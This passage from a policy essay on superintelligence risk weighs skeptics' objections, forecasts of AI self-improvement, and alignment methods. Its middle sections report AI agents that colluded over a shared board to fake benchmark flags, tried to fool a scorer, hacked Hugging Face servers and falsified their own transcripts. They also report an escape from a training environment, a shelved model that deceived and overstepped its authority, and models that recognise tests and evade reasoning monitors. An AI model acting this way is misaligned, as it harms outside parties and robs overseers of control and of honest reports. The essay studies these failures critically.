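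The joke is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one proof shows that superintelligence has arrived. But driving is not a relevant test, because the usual definition concerns intellectual work. A system could outdo every scientist and hacker and still be unable to drive.

The stronger claim that language models are a dead end no longer holds up, because a model built on one has helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. LeCun could answer that today's models also rely on reinforcement learning and other additions, so they are no longer the plain language models he criticized. That would save his claim but make it much less reassuring, because companies can keep adding things. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, skeptics used to say AI would matter only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars'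 worth of compute, but companies then got it by ordinary means.

*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reported in February LeCun's forecast that superintelligence may not arrive in his lifetime. The forecast is still unresolved. If he is right about the method, the question of whether to build superintelligence is only postponed, because he wants to build machines that foresee the results of their actions and make plans, and much of MIRI's argument is about machines that plan well.

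LeCun has "zero concerns" about the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He says the agents did what they were asked to do, and that OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. His criticism of OpenAI's security is plausible. An OpenAI safety researcher also blames poor cybersecurity at AI companies, but considers it a main reason AI may do "great harm to the world".

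LeCun's description of the agents is harder to accept, since they knew they were breaking instructions. He may mean that they were pursuing their assigned goal of doing well on the test. But pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means is a standard example of misalignment. His view implies that companies need better security rather than a slowdown, but better security is enough only if it improves as fast as the models do.

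### Hype and distraction

Some critics also suspect that companies talk about superintelligence to make their products sound impressive. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe. Fortune (2026) reported that some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, objected to accounts that described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations", a humanlike framing that OpenAI had encouraged.

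Companies do benefit from seeming powerful, and Dooms is right that such language can make an incident sound stranger than it was. But Hugging Face confirmed the break-in, and LeCun, who rejects the warnings, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the reverse accusation, that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but neither motive is evidence about what AI can do.

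The charge of distraction is more serious, because it can be true even if superintelligence is possible. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued that governments have limited attention, money and political capital. He pointed to the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies that year. They covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they largely ignored the reliability and economic risks of products already on sale. He also warned that treating AI as a security matter moves decisions into closed meetings that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

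Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical reasoning is less convincing now than when he wrote. He doubted that companies could sustain the rising cost of training, and he credited apparent AI discoveries to the scientists who had put the problems into a form that AI could work with. His political argument doesn't depend on either point.

The usual reply is that governments can deal with both kinds of harm, which O'Shaughnessy accepts in theory. Many of the same measures would help with both. An outside auditor can look for bias in a hiring program or deception in a frontier model, and liability applies to both. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on either side of their debate already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Yet the US government has taken no concrete action even on these, which suggests that the main obstacle is the government's difficulty in passing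 laws at all. Sanders campaigns against data centers as well as superintelligence.

Still, the 2023 commitments show that companies can use future dangers to avoid rules on present products. One safeguard is to ask whether each proposal would change anything a company does today. Skepticism about superintelligence is no reason to oppose laws against present harms. Jotwell's review of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that their argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

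Skeptics of superintelligence can still support restraining the race to build it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning will care less about the damage they do along the way.

### Who would be locked out

People in countries that are not building frontier AI object that they would share the risk of extinction but might get few of the benefits. If the United States and China built superintelligence, they could forbid everyone else to follow, much as the first nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If the two countries agreed on a ban before either had built it, the effect could be similar. They could keep the largest data centers and the strongest AI still permitted, while denying other countries the chips they needed to catch up.

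The loss could be greater than with nuclear weapons, because a superintelligence could be used to invent things. Countries without one might fall behind in medicine, energy and every other field, and never catch up.

This is a strong objection to a monopoly but a weaker one to a ban that applies to everyone. If nobody may build superintelligence, nobody can use it to hold others back, so smaller countries might gain the most from such a ban. That depends largely on whether inspectors could enter American and Chinese data centers, and whether other governments would have a vote on lifting the ban.

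The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. More than fifty years later, those powers still have nuclear weapons. Smaller countries would therefore have reason to insist on access to permitted AI, and on inspections of the strongest states, before signing an AI treaty.

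Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power. They argue that defending against superintelligence as a common enemy would put AI under central control, while preventing the abuses they fear most, such as attacks on democracy and growing inequality, often requires making powerful AI more widely available. Wide availability would help the countries that fear being locked out, but it would also make any later limit on superintelligence much harder to enforce.

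## How fast AI could improve itself

If AI improves gradually, governments can watch what each generation of models does and change course when something goes wrong. If AI takes over its own development and fits ten years of progress into six months, governments won't have time to do this, so they will have to decide beforehand whether to let AI take over. Even Narayanan, who expects slow change, makes an exception for this case. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that because alignment is still uncertain, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

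Speed would also make mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a possible future in which AI designs its own successors and only compute limits the pace. In a passage that the news site The Decoder quotes, Anthropic warns that rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

### The feedback loop

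AI research needs labor to think of ideas and write code, and compute to run the experiments that test those ideas. Once AI does the labor, better AI means more labor, which produces better AI. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates by itself only if each gain in capability adds more research than the next gain requires.

Suppose AI does all of a company's research, the company buys no new chips, and it takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software. It can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose also that each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before.

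If labor is all that matters, research output doubles too, and the next doubling of efficiency takes 12 × 1.6 ÷ 2 = 9.6 months. But experiments may matter as much as labor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, assumes so in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), using a standard formula from economics:

research output = √(labor × compute)

Twice the labor with the same compute then gives only 1.41 times the output, so the next doubling takes 12 × 1.6 ÷ 1.41 = 13.6 months.

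| Doubling of efficiency | Months if only labor matters | Months if experiments matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Third | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 17.4 |
| Fifth | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| All five | 40 | 78 |

If progress depends only on labor, the calculation implies infinitely many doublings within five years. That is impossible, so something the calculation leaves out, such as a physical limit on efficiency, would have to end the acceleration, though perhaps only after AI had become far more capable. If experiments matter as much as labor, progress keeps slowing, and the company has to buy more chips to maintain its earlier pace.

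The calculation counts only the number of AI researchers. A better model might also be a better researcher, so doubling efficiency could more than double AI labor. If experiments matter as much as labor, progress would still accelerate if each doubling of efficiency multiplied AI labor by more than 2.56 (1.6 squared).

Nobody knows how much extra labor would double the speed of AI progress, and estimates vary widely. Anthropic once estimated that it would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. If every doubling of labor has the same proportional effect, each one speeds up progress by about 35% under Redwood's guess and about 14% under Anthropic's. Much of the dispute over an intelligence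 explosion stems from this difference.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

A post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, and the discussion under it explain why. If coding used to take half an engineer's time and every piece of code still needed the same planning and checking, even instant coding could at most double the output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests engineers also ask Claude for work they would once have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

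Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

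Anthropic's tests of Claude avoid that problem. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. The best model made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude is therefore superhuman at this kind of task, where someone else sets the goal and a computer can score the result.

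Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time in April, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. The trend is informative, but the 64% overstates Claude's judgment because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

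In September, Anthropic began to publish regular figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research its AI performs, how well people can oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute.

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1% in February. The rise shows that Anthropic is quickly handing work over to Claude, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Staff probably delegate the easiest work first, and progress may still depend on the rest.

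The oversight figures can show whether people can see and interrupt what agents do on Anthropic's systems, but not whether a reviewer would notice a subtle or deliberate error in an experiment an agent designed. The compute figures help rule out another explanation for faster progress, since a company could also speed up its research by taking chips away from its customers.

OpenAI published a similar account in September. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This figure measures how much the researchers used AI, not how much research they produced. Because it covers only the heaviest users, it is also weak evidence about the typical researcher.

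### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence about results is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the main published support is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

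Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI's own contribution accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

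A similar jump has happened before without self-improvement. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and build models that reason step by step. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code then. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace once without starting a feedback loop, while an intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising.

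Cotra argues that even a steady doubling implies a great deal of AI labor. Since growth in training compute has not sped up, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Under her formula, that takes four to nine times as much labor, and perhaps ten times as much by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

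Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her estimate agrees with the staff's, which gives her argument some support. But the staff figure has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and the assumption that labor and experiments matter equally is a guess made for convenience. If a tenfold gain in labor only doubles the pace, that also suggests that the other inputs matter a lot.

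### Patel, Erdil and the forecasts

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade or more away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now thinks AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of why he changed his mind. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from high school competitions. In the autumn of 2026, it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies only need methods that train better models, and that persistent trial and error can find these even if no one understands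 why they work.

Patel is probably right that AI research needs less theory than mathematics does. But the comparison is weaker when it comes to testing ideas, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while the only sure way to learn whether a new method improves a frontier model is to train one with it.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, doubts that AI can keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that such a loop will go far in the next three years. Patel rounds this to about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040, because even if the loop didn't get far, AI would keep improving as companies added chips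 and data. Erdil was more skeptical in 2025, when the first part of Patel's interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil's opponent in the debate, thinks the chance of such an explosion is above 50% and that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

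These are personal judgments, and no one has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions. But a government can see that waiting is risky without choosing between them, because even Erdil's lowest figure leaves a one-in-ten chance that the decision will be needed before the end of 2029.

### Compute, experiments and data

The largest AI companies have been able to expand their compute faster than the world's supply grows because they started with a modest share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. In August 2026, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic would get about a third of the compute coming online that year. Once a few companies hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production allows.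 They could still move chips from serving customers to research, but only until no chips were left serving customers.

More efficient software would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so compute is not a fixed limit. But results from small experiments do not always hold at larger scale. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. Yet the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. If that happens often, AI researchers will need many expensive full-scale tests, however quickly they produce ideas.

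The argument about data is less clear. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes a study he funded, which found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs do. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering existing text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without becoming experts in anything else, so data may be less of a bottleneck than the finding suggests.

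This works less well for skills that nobody has written down or that take months to judge, such as running a factory. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that much of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can't game. Patel suggests measures such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. These would show whether it learns efficiently, but not whether it can do a particular job well.

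Current models do have this weakness. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November test of six models on the group's own work tasks. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the group expects of its employees. Kokotajlo expects such limitations to disappear quickly once AI research is automated. They might, but they could also prevent the explosion he is relying on to remove them.

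### What to watch for by the end of 2028

The most useful evidence would combine Anthropic's figures with repeated measurements like METR's. If Claude came to lead nearly all of the research and progress rose to three or four times the old rate without faster growth in compute, Patel and Kokotajlo would look right. If progress stayed at about double the old rate even with Claude leading that much of the research, something other than labor would be holding it back, as Erdil expects.

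A slowdown in the supply of chips would be another good test, because if AI progress still continued at full speed, that would show that software could drive it alone. The fast view would also gain support if models became reliable at ordinary jobs outside research without much new data about those jobs. It would lose support if models kept improving at mathematics and coding but still failed Epoch AI's work test.

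Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. People who expect an intelligence explosion would predict that too, so it wouldn't do much to show who is right. Kokotajlo's forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027 is easier to test, because it would count against him if people were still directing the work at the end of 2028.

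The evidence may also arrive late. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by July 15, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Outsiders therefore learned of the possible crossing nearly four months later. If progress accelerated as in the example where only labor matters, efficiency would eventually double within a delay of that length.

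## Whether AI smarter than people can be made safe

Rapid progress would leave developers less time to find out whether each new model is safe, but finding out is hard at any speed. Developers train a model by scoring its work, so training can go wrong wherever they can't tell good work from bad. A computer can check a mathematical proof more easily than it can check whether a long economic plan, or a new method for training AI, contains a flaw that the model missed or hid. As models become more capable than the people testing them, those people will struggle to check such work too.

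Researchers usually propose having AI help check AI, an approach called scalable oversight. One model might criticize another's work, or two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge. This works only if the checking model is honest and can catch mistakes the other model misses.

A capable model might also behave well only when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it if training rewarded good behavior mainly in situations that look like tests.

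### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well several models could exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages on a shared internal service.

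Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying how a group of AI agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Many expressed excitement when they found the others, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

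Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also examine how they had obtained their flags, so they set out to fool it. One agent with a large budget coordinated hundreds of others, and the agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. Some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the rest. Agents recruiting others pressured those with little budget left, and one appeal ended "please honor commit".

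Some agents thought they might find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers on July 11, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Many knew it was wrong. One reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went ahead after another agent posted the word GO and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

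The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

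### Why OpenAI did not stop it

Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, and the company connected its agents to the attack a day later. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage caused by agents in early July did not know about the board. They accidentally wiped the board during repairs, then let the tests resume.

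OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer in this kind of test.

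Those failures were ordinary negligence, which a company can fix, but the cause in training is more worrying. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training then rewarded it. The company thinks the message boards grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that training does not reliably instill the intended goals. The agents were pursuing good scores rather than power, but they took over servers because that seemed useful for scoring well.

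Wijk and colleagues also faced the problem of work that people cannot check. Many transcripts were millions of word fragments long, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

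Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but the investigators could not rule out others that were harder to detect. OpenAI had also limited the scope of the investigation, so it did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### The September pause and the shelved model

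On September 20, an OpenAI agent got out of a restricted training environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. Wu Hanying (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff began a review three minutes later. After a break-in in July, the alarm had come days later.

Staff took longer to stop the agent, ending the training run only after two and a half hours. OpenAI had said in August that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It may not have put this alert in that class. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch had failed.

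Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Within hours, the company paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

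On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in an evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorized task and in another of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Yet OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

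So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will also be better aligned. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard for passing them, and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later.

### How often models cheat

Outside tests now allow comparisons between companies. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its researchers run each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeat each variant five times. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating can mean interfering with the scoring, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or doing something off limits. In one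 scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
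| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, and says it pays for the public tests itself. However, it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it is not fully independent of them.

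Anthropic's and Google's newer models cheat less than the older ones in the table, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating when they try. But even a low rate matters when companies run many agents. If 256 agents each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be about 87%.

If one AI agent cheats on a task, others might copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Companies usually measure cheating by testing agents alone, which could badly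 understate how much a large group would cheat.

### Models that recognize a test

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra are mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

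*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the system card, OpenAI's technical account of the model's safety. According to those passages, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Some of its good behavior might therefore depend on its noticing a test. The good scores still have some value, because a model can recognize a test and behave the same way elsewhere, but testers need another way to find out whether it does.

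OpenAI accepted a version of this point in September, when it added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Training on written principles

Developers can make a model's good behavior less dependent on tests by training it on written principles instead of scoring it only on individual tasks. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper by Anthropic researchers, introduced a method in which a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and further training favors the ones it rates higher.

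Written principles are easier for the public to criticize than millions of separate scores. They may also help a model in situations its developers didn't foresee. But a model can state a principle correctly and still break it. The agent that hesitated before attacking Hugging Face had correctly stated the relevant rule, but a message from another agent was enough to make it go ahead.

OpenAI now trains models to distrust unauthorized instructions and rewards them for stopping safely when a task is impossible. These are sensible responses to what went wrong in July. But the rewards come from an AI judge that only approximates human judgment, and a model could learn to satisfy the judge without adopting the principles being taught.

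### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings directly. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, such as a city or a bug in a program. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes as expected.

Studying a model's internals partly addresses the problem of models that recognize tests. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the thought of being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed.

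Those results are encouraging, but researchers had planted the goal and the teams knew there was something to find. Current methods explain only part of what happens inside a large model, so finding no sign of deception doesn't show that there is none. Developers also can't just train a model until the warning signs disappear, because it might learn to deceive in ways their tools don't detect.

### Monitorability

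People's ability to monitor AI models today depends heavily on the models working through hard problems in writing before they act. Another model can read that reasoning, called a chain of thought, and alert staff to trouble.

The July attack is good evidence for this method. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but did not tamper with their reasoning, in which they often said plainly that they were cheating. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

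A model's written reasoning isn't always a full account of how it reached its answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Developers therefore have to leave some bad reasoning unpenalized to keep it visible.

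Competition may also make AI models harder to monitor. If a company found that models reasoned faster in an internal form that people could not read, it would have to give up that speed to keep its monitors useful.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so critics can look for the weakest one. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. For AI, outside assessors, such as evaluators embedded in AI companies, could check the evidence.

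*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, lists four arguments an AI developer could make that its system is safe: the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it from causing one, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

Of these arguments that a model is safe, weakness is the easiest to test, but developers of the strongest models are becoming less able to use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Developers can still point to safeguards to argue that such a model is safe. A superintelligence might defeat any safeguard people designed, so its developer would have to rely mostly on its trustworthiness,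 which is the hardest thing to demonstrate.

A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry found that its recently completed safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. AI companies could similarly assume that a model must be safe because it has passed every test.

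### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that has no goals, to avoid the problems an agent's goals can cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes a two-part design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Neither is designed to pursue outcomes in the world. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

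Scientist AI would learn from human writing without imitating it. Given a politician's statement that a tax cut will create jobs, it would estimate how likely the statement is to be true and separately infer why the politician made it. It would also consider several theories at once. If two theories fitted the evidence equally well but only one implied that a drug was poisonous, it would report its uncertainty instead of choosing one theory.

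Bengio would use Scientist AI for scientific research and as a check on ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate was too high. The limit would have to be very low. If an agent took 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

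If it works, the design removes the motive to deceive, but nobody has yet built a version that rivals frontier models. Anyone with access could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Companies sell agents because customers want work done, so a law might have to restrict agents before many companies chose a system that only gives advice. The design could be valuable much sooner as a check on other AI, since companies could add it to the agents they already sell.

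### Whether stronger models make failures more dangerous

The events of 2026 support some optimism. OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack in July, but only 15 minutes to notice the escape in September. It withheld a model that did badly in its tests, and the lowest cheating rates are now around 1%. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, and researchers learned a lot from the incident. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to keep learning from weaker systems in this way.

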